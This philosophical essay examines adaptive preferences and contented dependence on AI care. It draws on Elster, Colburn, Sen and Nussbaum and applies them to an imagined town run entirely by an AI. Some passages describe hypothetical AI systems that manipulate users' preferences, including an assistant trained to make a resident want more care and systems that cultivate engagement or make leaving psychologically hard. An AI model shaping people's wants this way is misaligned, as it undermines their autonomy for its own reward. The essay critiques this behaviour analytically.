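# Adaptive preferences and contented dependence on AI care

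## What are adaptive preferences, and what is contented dependence?

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person has because other options were, or seemed, closed to them. Philosophers usually explain the idea with Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes, then says that they are sour and he doesn't want them. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable, and his term "adaptive preferences" became standard. Contented dependence is a related condition in which a person cannot manage without a carer and prefers to stay that way. Some writers on artificial intelligence now fear that many people could come to depend on AI in this way.

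The fable fits Elster's idea only roughly, as the philosopher Richard Holton observes in his preface to the book's 2016 edition. A fox who calls ripe grapes sour is mistaken about the grapes. If he had still believed they were sweet but stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake. This second case is harder because the fox's wants now match his world, and if that match is all that matters, changing what he wants is as good as bringing him the grapes.

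Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarianism, the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most welfare. His target was the versions that count welfare as satisfied wants. He opens his chapter *Sour grapes* (2016 in the online edition) by asking "why should individual want satisfaction be the criterion of justice and social choice", when the process that shaped the wants may already have settled the choice. Suppose a council consults everyone's preferences to decide who may enter a vineyard. The fox reports no interest in grapes, so the council keeps him out and records no loss of welfare. But he lost interest because he was convinced he would never get in. The council can hardly justify the exclusion by a preference that the exclusion produced. In an earlier version of the chapter, *Sour grapes* (1982, online 2010), Elster wrote that every variety of utilitarianism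 faces this problem, whether it assesses single acts or general rules, totals or averages welfare, and measures the strength of wants or only ranks them.

The bare definition covers a great deal, because everyone's wants form within a limited set of options. If a villager is indifferent to sailing because she grew up far from the sea, most people would not find that suspicious. So most authors add a further condition, though they disagree about which. Elster's is that the change happened without the person's knowledge or control.

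### Preference, well-being and autonomy

A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another. What they prefer may not be what is good for them. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of someone who craves a slice of cherry pie without knowing he has developed a severe allergy to cherries.

Well-being is what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that it consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Contentment, the feeling of being satisfied with one's life, can differ from well-being on all three views, though hedonism brings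 the two closest together. On the standard desire theory, as Heathwood notes, a desire is fulfilled if the thing wanted actually happens, whether or not the person feels fulfilled. So a man whose wife is deceiving him may be perfectly content while something he cares about very much is going wrong.

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own motives and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move them are independent and authentic. Theories of autonomy usually include conditions of competence (rational thought, self-control, no systematic self-deception) and conditions of authenticity, often the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. A person can meet these conditions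 in general but fail them in one respect, like a smoker who runs her own life well but cannot control her smoking. We can therefore ask whether a single preference is autonomous, as well as whether the whole person is.

There is a practical reason to be careful about calling contented dependants non-autonomous. Autonomy ordinarily protects adults from having other people decide things for their own good, while a lack of it, as in young children, invites care and paternalism. On the usual reasoning, then, calling dependants non-autonomous weakens their protection against still more management by others.

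### Why satisfy preferences at all?

Elster's question has force because many people judge an arrangement by whether it satisfies preferences. One reason to do so, which Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, is that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Desire theorists can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them.

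Economists also wanted a way to measure welfare. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that welfare consisted in states of consciousness, and he proposed to measure these indirectly, using money to gauge people's desires and aversions. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi made this a principle, writing that in deciding what is good for an individual, the ultimate criterion "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". The principle has moral appeal because it stops officials from overruling people about their own lives.

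Judging a life by its satisfied desires becomes a problem when whoever satisfies a desire also created it. Derek Parfit imagined offering to improve someone's life by injecting them with an addictive drug. They would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he would always have one ready. If a life goes better the more its satisfied desires outweigh its frustrated ones, accepting would improve the person's life, but Parfit expected few people to accept.

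Desire theorists can reply by counting only the desires that people want to have, or only their desires about their life as a whole, but this seems to leave out people who never form such desires. They can also count only what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. That deals with the cherry pie case, but it may not deal with a fox who has every fact about grapes and has stopped caring about them. Heathwood himself lists adaptive preferences among the objections that the theory may be unable to accommodate, though he maintains that it remains a leading theory of well-being.

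AI researchers took over much of this apparatus. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the result the "preferentist" approach to alignment, alignment being the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Its convenience is easy to see. "Values" is a vague word, whereas researchers can infer preferences from choices and express them as a single number for a system to maximise. The most common model for the inference, in their account, is

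$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person makes choice $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of that choice, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing what is best for them by their own standards. Researchers use the model in reverse to infer the utilities that would explain the choices they observe.

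This inference doesn't account for how a preference formed. Suppose the vine is lowered until the fox can reach the grapes, and he now walks past them nine times out of ten. With $\beta = 1$, the model puts the utility of walking past above that of eating by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. It gives the same number for a fox who never liked grapes as for one who gave up on them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of training language models, relies on the same kind of inference. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function (a rule that gives each answer a number) to the comparisons, and then they train the model to produce answers that score highly. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. By their count, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in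 for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% did not define values. Some of this dominance comes from the sample, since they collected papers that cited four well-known ones, three of which are about learning from human preferences or feedback. They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static, which is the figure most relevant to adaptive preferences. It deserves little weight, however, because two readers of the same paper agreed on this point only about half the time, compared with about 85% for whether preferences stood in for values.

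Assuming that preferences are fixed does less harm when the observer doesn't influence them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts the worry in economic terms. By relying on preferences, economists avoid ruling on what a good life is, which protects people who want to live differently. That restraint looks fragile once an AI system shapes the preferences it observes, for example by learning which emotional states keep a person engaged or by making it psychologically hard to leave.

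### Dependence, and being content with it

Total care is an arrangement in which an AI meets a person's needs and makes most practical decisions for them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes something close to it, in which a vastly more intelligent system relieves people of the fatigue of deciding and chooses their dinner, their job, whom they date and how they vote. The paper calls these people "happy slaves" who have exchanged their autonomy for relief. Calling them slaves prejudges whether someone could live this way and still govern her own life.

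The term "contented dependence" is meant to leave the question open, and it has two parts that are easy to confuse. Dependence is a matter of abilities and options. To find out whether a woman depends on her carer, we ask whether she could feed herself, handle her money and find her way about if the care stopped, and whether she would have anywhere else to go. Contentment is an attitude, which we learn about by asking what she prefers. A man recovering from a stroke may depend on his nurse for everything and resent it, while a rich woman may be delighted with her cook and still be able to make her own supper. A satisfaction survey is therefore very weak evidence about dependence, as is a skills test about what people want.

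Dependence and contentment may still cause one another. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that people who lean on AI find it increasingly hard to function unaided, grow uneasy without its guidance, and in advanced cases experience their dependence as a preference instead of a deficit. The paper calls this end state "preference inversion". It is a prediction from a theoretical model and has not been observed in a population. If it is right, dependence sometimes produces contentment, much as the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them. The reverse could also happen, with people liking being looked after from the start and later losing skills they no longer use.

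### A town under total care

Imagine a town in which one AI system looks after everybody. It supplies food, housing, medicine and company, plans the residents' days and settles most practical matters before they come up. When visitors ask the residents whether they would rather live some other way, all of them say they prefer things as they are. Five of these residents appear again later in this report.

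Ana applied to run a business, but the town's rules shut her out. She now says she never wanted one. Her case is the closest to the fox's. Like him, she may be wrong about something, in her case her own past, and still be sincere about what she wants today.

No rule or wall stops Ben from leaving, but over the years he has lost the skills he would need outside. Whether he still has the option to leave depends on whether having an option means being allowed to do something or being able to do it.

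Chloe's parents already lived under the arrangement when she was born. She has known nothing else, so she has not given up any earlier wish. Elster discusses how adaptive preferences form as well as how they change, and if Chloe's preference is adaptive, it has been so from the beginning.

Dev has lived with and without total care, compared the two, and chosen care. He can still leave. He is content with total care but, strictly speaking, not in contented dependence, because he could manage without it.

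Eva has a personal assistant whose training rewarded it for making her want more care, and she does want more. She may have formed this preference without any option being closed to her. In that respect, she is more like the person who took Parfit's injection than the fox.

All five give visitors the same answer, so a system that learned only from such answers would conclude that they have the same preference. Any reason for treating them differently has to come from their histories or from the alternatives each of them has.

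The concept is also hard to apply to this town because philosophers developed it mainly for people who have too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes adaptive preferences as accommodations to oppressive conditions, and one of its central cases is poor working women in India who stay with violent husbands. It also describes a successful, popular student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards. She isn't poor, but the complaint is still that she lacks something, a healthier sense of her own worth. An open textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes people whose subjective well-being is higher than their objective circumstances warrant. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose work later discussions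 draw on, also had deprivation in mind.

Total care gives the town's residents plenty without their needing to act to get it, so it is not obvious that they are more content than their circumstances warrant. If doing things for oneself is part of a good life, they lack something important and may have adapted to the lack, as the fox did. If it is mainly a means to food, safety and company, they already have what it would provide. The older cases seldom help decide between these possibilities, because most of the people in them lacked both the goods and the power to get them. It is an open question whether the concept of adaptive preferences also applies to people who lack only the power.

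## What did Elster think was wrong with sour grapes?

Elster objects to the way the fox lost interest, which happens in three steps. First, an option is closed, or seems to be, as when the fox jumps and can't reach the grapes. Then it hurts to go on wanting them. LibreTexts describes this pain as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. Finally, the desire fades, and the discomfort fades with it. The fox doesn't decide any of this. As Holton summarizes it in his preface to *Sour grapes*, a blind mechanism that Elster calls a drive brings the fox's desires into line with the world "behind his back". If someone asked the fox why he was leaving, he would talk about the taste of the grapes without mentioning that he couldn't reach them.

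The fox does benefit from deciding that the grapes are sour. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster prints at the head of his chapter in *Sour grapes*, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. Elster has no general objection to people fitting their wants to what they can have. He calls it "character planning" when someone sees that she can't have a thing and deliberately works on herself until she no longer minds. His models are the Stoics and the Buddhists. In another of the chapter's epigraphs, Serge Kolm says the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if the fox had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

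Elster stresses in his preface that character planning has limits, and admits he was once too enthusiastic about it. Some states come only as by-products of doing something else. Nobody becomes spontaneous by trying, and most insomniacs who try to fall asleep make things worse. Someone who resolves every morning to stop wanting grapes may have the same trouble, since the resolution reminds her of them.

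### Processes that resemble sour grapes

When Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, he limits his options but still longs to go to the sirens. This is precommitment. The fox's wants instead change to fit his options. Both can happen together. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, cites Elster's example of marriage, in which a person deliberately gives up some options and her wants may then adapt to their absence without her planning it.

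Learning is harder for an observer to distinguish from sour grapes. Mongin takes from Elster the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and goes back to the country. He may know something about the two lives that his neighbours don't, or he may just be acting from habit. If he has learned something, his preference rests on what he found out, and he would have it even if the city had offered him every chance to stay. The fox has learned only that he can't reach the grapes, which is no evidence that they are sour.

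With addiction, having the thing sustains the desire for it, whereas the fox changes his mind because he can't have the grapes. Manipulation requires a manipulator, who may influence someone even when all their options are open, while sour grapes only requires that an option be out of reach. A manipulator could still exploit the fox's tendency to adapt by raising the vine on purpose.

### Two complaints against utilitarianism

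Elster's first complaint is that if people adapt completely, the instruction to satisfy their preferences gives no guidance. Let $u_s(t)$ stand for how highly people living under arrangement $s$ would rate arrangement $t$. People are fully adaptable if

$$u_s(s) \ge u_s(t) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t$$

Such people will rate whatever a planner imposes on them at least as high as any alternative. A utilitarian could still compare how intensely each arrangement satisfies them. But if every arrangement satisfies them equally, only cost is left to compare, and the planner has no reason to provide anything better than the cheapest one.

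This is a limiting case. Real people adapt only partly, so their preferences still rule out many arrangements. For example, I wouldn't expect anyone to adapt to constant toothache.

The second complaint, that the vineyard council can't cite an indifference it caused, needs only one adapted preference. It doesn't imply that the council should override the fox and make him eat grapes. The council could open the gate and let him walk past it if he likes.

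The complaint would also hold if the fox knew what had happened to him. Suppose he had noticed and spent a winter training himself, like a Stoic, not to care about grapes. His indifference would then be his own achievement, but the locked gate would still have caused it, so the council still couldn't cite it in favour of the lock. Elster needs the fox to be unaware for a different claim, that the fox's preference is not autonomous. One can accept the complaint about justification while rejecting everything Elster says about autonomy.

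### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's larger example, as Mongin sets it out, is historical and involves three states of society: preindustrial life ($x$), actual industrial life ($y$), and a fairer industrial society ($z$) that people could imagine but could not have. People who had lived through the change compared $y$ with $z$, which made $y$ look worse. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

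| | Preindustrial life ($x$) | Industrial life as it was ($y$) | Fairer industrial life ($z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before industrialisation | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Rating after industrialisation | 3 | 5 | 9 |

A utilitarian who compares people's satisfaction with their own situation at each time finds a fall from 6 to 5. Elster thinks something still improved, because people's wants became more autonomous. One of his signs of autonomy is that a person's favorite option is one she can't get. The workers show this sign because they want $z$ and have to settle for $y$, while the villagers already have the thing they rate highest.

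Mongin has two worries about this. One is that the utilitarian needs only two of the six numbers, while Elster needs all of them, including the villagers' ratings of factories that nobody had built, and it is odd to suppose that they had any. The other is that Elster's signs of autonomy can conflict. Elster tentatively suggests a second sign, that an autonomous change of preference should not reverse a person's strict ranking of two options. The ranking of $x$ and $y$ has reversed here, so the workers fail this criterion although they pass the first.

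I think Elster is right that people can become less satisfied as they become more independent, but frustration is a poor measure of independence. An advertiser can make people want things they can't afford, and someone may have exactly what she wants because she chose well or was lucky. The residents of the imagined town say they want nothing beyond their reach, but that is only a reason to look into how their preferences formed.

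### Free to do it and free not to do it

Elster also proposed a more direct test. If a person is free either to do something or not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped her desire to do it. For example, if a woman stays in a town she is free to leave, her wish to stay cannot come from being unable to leave.

Passing the test shows that a preference did not come from a lack of alternatives, but someone could still have planted it by other means. Eva, whose assistant was rewarded in training for making her want more care, might pass easily. Failing the test proves little, because many people want to do what they would have to do anyway, such as a prisoner who really likes the prison library.

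The test requires the ability to do otherwise as well as the formal right. Ben has a formal right to leave the town but no longer the ability, so he doesn't pass, and his wish to stay may be adaptive. A test meant to detect sour grapes has to count inability as well as prohibition because nobody in the fable forbids the fox to eat the grapes. He is too short to reach them, and that is enough to start the process of adaptation, because he suffers from wanting what he can't get, whatever stops him from getting it.

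That still doesn't show that Ben's preference is adaptive, because the preference may have come first. If he already preferred total care while he could cook, budget and find lodgings, losing those skills can't have produced the preference, though it may help to sustain it now. If he used to talk about leaving and stopped as he lost his skills, his case looks much more like the fox's.

Ben's beliefs also matter. The process starts when an option seems closed, so the test should require that a person knows she is free. Someone who wrongly thinks she is trapped can adapt to a constraint that doesn't exist. But suppose Ben has never noticed that he lost his skills, because the system has met every need before he could fail at anything. He thinks he could leave whenever he liked. He then has nothing to feel frustrated about, so Elster's mechanism can't explain his contentment, even though he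 is more dependent than he realises. The test is therefore useful if Ben knows his situation, but much less so if he doesn't.

The test's result also depends on when it is applied. If the town repealed the rule that kept Ana from running a business, she would immediately be free to run one or not, but it would be strange to conclude that her lack of interest had stopped being sour grapes overnight. Wants can outlast their causes, so it makes more sense to apply the test to the period when the want formed, and then wait a while after the repeal to see what she does.

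### Colburn's criticism

Elster says that the fox's preference isn't autonomous, but he never quite defines autonomy. He treats it as what remains after we discard the desires that bad processes have shaped. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we can't use autonomy to explain why sour grapes is a bad process if we need a list of bad processes to define autonomy.

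Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning, which is deliberately shaping one's own desires. The fox and the Stoic, who plans his character, both stop wanting what they can't have, but Elster faults only the fox. Colburn finds three different accounts of this contrast in Elster's text.

One way Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning is that sour grapes is a "purely causal process", while people plan their characters on purpose. But a decision to change one's wants also has causes, so having causes doesn't distinguish the two unless character planners escape ordinary causation, which Elster doesn't argue.

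Colburn argues that being unconscious isn't enough to make the fox's change a problem, since most wants arise unconsciously. People don't usually make themselves hungry before lunch or sleepy at bedtime, and a theory of autonomy that made nearly all eating and sleeping suspect would be absurdly strict.

Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas in character planning a person's higher-order preferences, her preferences about what to prefer, do the shaping. Colburn tests this with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wants, and without noticing it she suppresses her reluctance. By the higher-order criterion she counts as a character planner. Yet her wish to be obedient may itself be a case of sour grapes, if she acquired it because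 her society had so little room for independent women. The criterion fails in the other direction too. Someone who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more of it. Plain hunger is doing the shaping, and she is obviously planning. (Whether endorsing one's own wants is enough to make them autonomous is a larger question, which comes up again with people who choose to give up choosing.)

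Colburn proposes covert influence instead. An influence on a preference is covert if it explains the preference only while the person is unaware of it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Each of them thinks they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learn about the frames, they may lose the desire, keep it as an unwelcome craving, or decide they have good reasons of their own to want ice cream. In each case, they can no longer sincerely want it just because of the frames.

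Hunger is different, since a man who learns that he wants lunch because his blood sugar is low still wants it for that reason. Colburn can therefore condemn the cinema's covert influence without condemning hunger. His objection is based on autonomy, which he thinks consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Normally, anyone explaining why a person cares about something would include her own explanation. If she plays the harp because she thinks it worth doing well, an observer will say the same. When the influence is covert, the observer has to set her explanation aside, so we can't say that she decided for herself.

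The fox couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach, whereas the Stoic knows what he is doing and why.

I find this the best available repair of Elster's account, with some reservations. Colburn claims that adaptive preference formation is always covert, which seems too strong unless it is true by definition. I have no desire to visit Neptune, I am fairly sure this is because I can't, and knowing the cause doesn't make me want to go. Colburn might say that my indifference now rests on a sensible policy of not wanting what I can't have, but I don't remember adopting one. He also concedes that his repair will persuade only people who accept his conception of autonomy.

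David Zimmerman, whom Colburn cites in a note, raises a different worry. Someone whose options have shrunk drastically may consciously try to get rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation and finds it much more troubling than ordinary character planning, but he doubts that Elster can tell the two apart. The covertness criterion doesn't separate them either, since she hides nothing from herself. Colburn claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, so he can consistently say that something else is wrong with her situation, but he doesn't say what.

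Luc Bovens, whose view Colburn also reports in a note, distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by the preferences a person ends up with. The fox changes his mind about some particular grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes worth eating. He still likes sweet fruit, so his new ranking fits poorly with his other tastes. A character planner typically revises the reasons behind the ranking as well. Zimmerman objects that the distinction should not rest on the content of the preferences, and that Bovens therefore overlooks important kinds of adaptation. For example, a fox might come to despise sweetness in general and adopt a philosophy of plain living, without noticing that the change began with grapes he couldn't reach. His reasons would now be consistent, but he would still be unaware of the process that produced them. Colburn sides with Zimmerman, and I think he is right,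 although the mismatch Bovens describes can still be a useful clue.

### Ana's refused application

Ana's application is good evidence that she once wanted to run a business. She denies that she ever did, which makes character planning unlikely, because someone who had deliberately given up an ambition would normally remember having had it.

Ana's indifference may have other explanations. She may still want the business and be saving face, in which case her preference hasn't changed. She may have learned from watching a friend go bankrupt, or simply lost interest as she got older. Her indifference is sour grapes only if she would have stayed interested had the town said yes. We can't observe that, but we could look at people who applied at the same time and succeeded. If most of them are still glad to be in business ten years later, age and experience become less plausible explanations of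 Ana's indifference.

Elster's freedom test doesn't rule out sour grapes in Ana's case, because she was free not to run a business but was never free to run one. Mongin reports another of Elster's ideas, that adaptation tends to overshoot while deliberate planning need not. Ana only had to stop wanting a business to be at peace with the refusal, but she has also forgotten ever wanting one. This is weak evidence of adaptation, since, as Mongin notes, Elster supplies no test of the idea, and in practice people mix the two processes.

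Colburn's criterion suggests a more practical step, showing Ana the application. She might be shaken and find that she wants the business after all. She might say, "So I did. But I've seen what the hours are like, and I'd rather have my evenings." Then she has a reason that still holds once she knows about the application, and her preference is much sounder than it was that morning, whatever its origin. Or she might insist that somebody forged the form, which would suggest that her contentment still depends on not knowing where it came from.

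I think Ana's preference, before anyone shows her the form, is probably adaptive in Elster's sense and probably not autonomous in Colburn's. This judgment about one preference gives nobody grounds to doubt her general competence or to make her open a shop. If she reads the application, thinks it over for a month and still doesn't want a business, that is a good reason not to press one on her. But even then, the town can't defend the rule that shut her out by pointing out that she doesn't mind.

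### Liking what one is given

Ana belittles what she can't have, but many residents of the town might not. They may like the food, the company and the free afternoons, and have no particular opinion about life elsewhere. Elster's mechanism fits them much less well.

Elster saw the difference himself. Mongin quotes his remark that adaptive preferences typically involve "downgrading the inaccessible options", while character planners tend to upgrade the accessible ones. Mongin adds that this is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero point. Suppose a resident at first rates total care at 5 and living independently at 7. If she lowers independence to 3, or instead grows fond of care and raises it to 9, care ends up ahead by 2. The second pair of ratings is the first with 4 added to each. Adding a constant doesn't change what anyone chooses, and the constant cancels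 out of the model that researchers use to infer preferences from choices. A system that inferred her preferences only from her choices therefore could not distinguish growing fond of care from thinking less of independence.

Elster's contrast also leaves out a common case, in which people grow fond of what they are used to without planning to and without thinking less of the alternatives. Mongin distinguishes preferences that depend on what a person can get from preferences that depend on the person's current situation. The fox's preference is of the first kind. Elster also mentions a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London, and in London whenever he is in Paris. He can go to either city, so his preference depends on where he is. A woman who enjoys having breakfast brought to her because she has had it every day for years is more like this man than like the fox, though unlike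 him she likes what she already has. If the town gave her a kitchen and cooking lessons, she might well enjoy the breakfast just as much, which would be some evidence that her enjoyment did not come from lacking a kitchen.

Chloe, who was born under total care, resembles the fox even less. Elster's term is broad enough to cover her, but the process he describes begins with a want that someone can't satisfy, and she never had one. She had no frustration to relieve by thinking less of life outside. Her upbringing may have prevented the want from arising, but this needn't have been hidden from her. She could read a full history of the town, understand why she likes living there, and go on liking it for the same reasons. The way her preference formed may therefore give no grounds for objection, so anyone who thinks something has gone wrong for Chloe will have to look at what she is able to do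 and be.

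## What did Sen and Nussbaum add?

While Elster looks at how Chloe came to prefer total care, Sen and Nussbaum start with what she is able to do and be, and they treat her satisfaction as weak evidence of that. On their approach, someone who has never hoped for more may be as badly off as someone who stopped hoping.

### Small mercies

Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) discusses how families divide food, medical care and work. Observers of rural India had often remarked that a woman asked about her own welfare might find the question unintelligible, or answer it by describing how her family was doing. Sen thinks it is a serious mistake to conclude, as some scholars did, that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such a society. Hunger harms a woman whether or not she has any view about her welfare. If she doesn't see herself as having separate interests, she won't protest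 when the men of the house get more to eat, so her outlook helps the inequality last. Such outlooks also change, for example when women take paid work.

Sen gives several explanations for contentment among people who have very little. They may be used to inequality, be unaware that society could be different, have lost hope, or accept the established order as legitimate. Someone in that position has good reason to take pleasure in "small mercies", because limiting her desires to what seems feasible saves her from serious disappointment. A measure of happiness or satisfied desire will miss much of what she lacks. Sen thinks this should embarrass utilitarians. An underfed and overworked person is deeply deprived, he writes, "no matter what the utility metrics say".

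Only part of this resembles Elster's fox. A woman who has never heard of a better life has no frustrated desire to get rid of, and one who limits her hopes because she expects disappointment may be doing so deliberately, which brings her closer to Elster's character planner. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), which draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education, contrasts Elster's concern with sour grapes and after-the-fact rationalisation with Sen and Nussbaum's greater concern with self-abnegation. Sen does not need to separate the unconscious cases from the deliberate ones, since low expectations hide deprivation in both.

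Low expectations can also make the deprivation worse. Sen describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, in which everyone gains by living together but the members disagree about who gets what. He starts from the mathematician John Nash's solution to such bargaining problems, which selects the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what each would have if cooperation broke down. Suppose a husband and wife share 12 units of food, and either of them would have 4 alone. If each cares only about their own share, the wife's share $x$ is the one that maximises

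$$(x - 4)(8 - x)$$

which is 6. Now suppose that, when she considers her own interest, she gives her share a weight of three-quarters and her husband's a weight of one-quarter. Her gain as she sees it becomes $0.5x - 1$, and the share that maximises $(0.5x - 1)(8 - x)$ is 5. She gets less food because she attaches less value to her own well-being. The numbers are invented, but Sen argues for the direction of the effect.

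Her share also depends on what she could manage alone. If she cared only about her own share but could manage only 2 units alone, she would again end up with 5. A bad deal in one period, such as no schooling or no chance to work outside the home, weakens her position in the next, so her disadvantage grows. Ben's position is weakening in a similar way, since each year in the town leaves him less able to live anywhere else.

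### The Bengal health survey

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine. This is very probably the survey that Lal and Seal (1949) reported in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* for the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health. It covered many widows and widowers and recorded how they rated their own health. Writers usually report that nearly half of the widowers called themselves ill or in indifferent health, while hardly any of the widows did. Widows were among the most neglected people in Bengal, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. Sen argued that they had learned to expect very little.

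This fits his argument but doesn't prove it. The widowers may have been older or sicker, and only a medical check on the same people would show how accurate each group's answers were. Rating one's health is also a judgment of fact, not a preference. A widow's wants need not have changed for her to say she is well. She might have got used to pain, think it improper to complain to an official, or never have known what good health feels like.

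Later research shows that self-reports can hide disease, but that poverty doesn't reliably make people say they are well. Sen repeated his warning about self-reported illness in the *British Medical Journal* in 2002. According to *In general, how do you feel today?*, defenders of self-reports answer that the reports are useful in their own right because people's perceptions largely determine whether they seek care. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. But hypertension often has no symptoms, so many of these people may not have known they had it. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* reports no significant difference between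 richer and poorer Indians in how they valued states of health, and cites work by Subramanian and colleagues in which poorer people reported more illness.

Death rates avoid the problem because they don't depend on what anyone perceives, and they include women who died of neglect, whom a satisfaction survey would miss. Sen noted in 1987 that Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries had 97. If India had matched the average African ratio, it would have had about 30 million more women. Sen takes such figures as a crude sign of how differently societies treat men and women in matters of life and death.

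### Capability and functioning

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. If a woman is fasting for religious reasons in a house full of food, and a man has no food, both are undernourished, so they have the same functioning. But the woman could eat, so the conditions open to her are {fed, unfed}, while the only one open to the man is {unfed}.

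A government that aimed at capabilities would give the starving man food and leave the fasting woman alone, whereas one that aimed at functionings would have to feed her against her will. A person can decline to use an opportunity without being deprived, but someone who lacks the opportunity is deprived even if she says she doesn't mind. If the man said he had never cared for eating, he would still have no choice but to go hungry.

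It is often hard to tell whether someone who declines an opportunity had it. LibreTexts points out that a person may have a capability but believe it isn't available to her, or that people like her shouldn't use it. An observer would then wrongly read her refusal as a free choice. Tania Burchardt looked for this in data on British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. David Clark reviewed the evidence on poor countries and found only limited support for widespread adaptation, and he thought the evidence was often difficult to interpret.

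### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences, including some of women's preferences about their own lives, are a bad basis for social policy. She made the same argument at greater length a year earlier in her book *Women and Human Development*, basing it on the lives of women she met in India.

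Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. It didn't occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest either arrangement. She thought things would stay as they were, and she didn't waste time longing for anything else.

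The remaining case is a group of severely malnourished women in a desert area near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Then a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions. By the time Nussbaum talked to them, they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were also much more discontented than before, so judged by satisfaction, the programme had made things worse.

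Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. One is "subjective welfarism", the view that all existing preferences count equally in politics and that policy should add them up. She thinks it comes from an admirable respect for people and their choices. But a government that followed it would have to leave the kiln's wages alone because Jayamma accepted them, and leave the village without clean water because nobody there asked for any. The other extreme is what she calls "platonism", the view that people's actual desires have no bearing on what is good or just. Its adherents care about justice but ignore what people learn from experience. It surely matters that the women near Mahabubnagar are happy with the changes and wouldn't go back.

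Nussbaum also criticises economists who equate a preference with the choice that reveals it. Nobody can tell what an action expresses without interpreting it. Jayamma could go to work at the kiln every morning whether she approves of her wage, resents it, or has never thought about it.

Nussbaum's standard is a list of ten central capabilities, which she intends as a basis for constitutional guarantees. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Her argument for the list is philosophical and doesn't start from what people currently want. Desires still help in drawing it up, and they give it limited support because she expects informed people would mostly want what is on it. She doubts that a purely procedural test of preferences could replace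 the list. She argues that any acceptable procedure would already contain so many judgments about what is valuable that it would amount to a list.

### From the history of a preference to what a person lacks

Elster objected that the fox's indifference formed without his awareness. Nussbaum also mentions causes of bad preferences, including habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions. But she wants clean water in the village because people need it, and she could give the same reason if the women had been demanding it all along. A fox who has just eaten and calls some out-of-reach grapes sour is a perfect example of Elster's process, but he has lost nothing important. A hungry fox who keeps howling for the grapes is deprived, even though he hasn't adapted at all.

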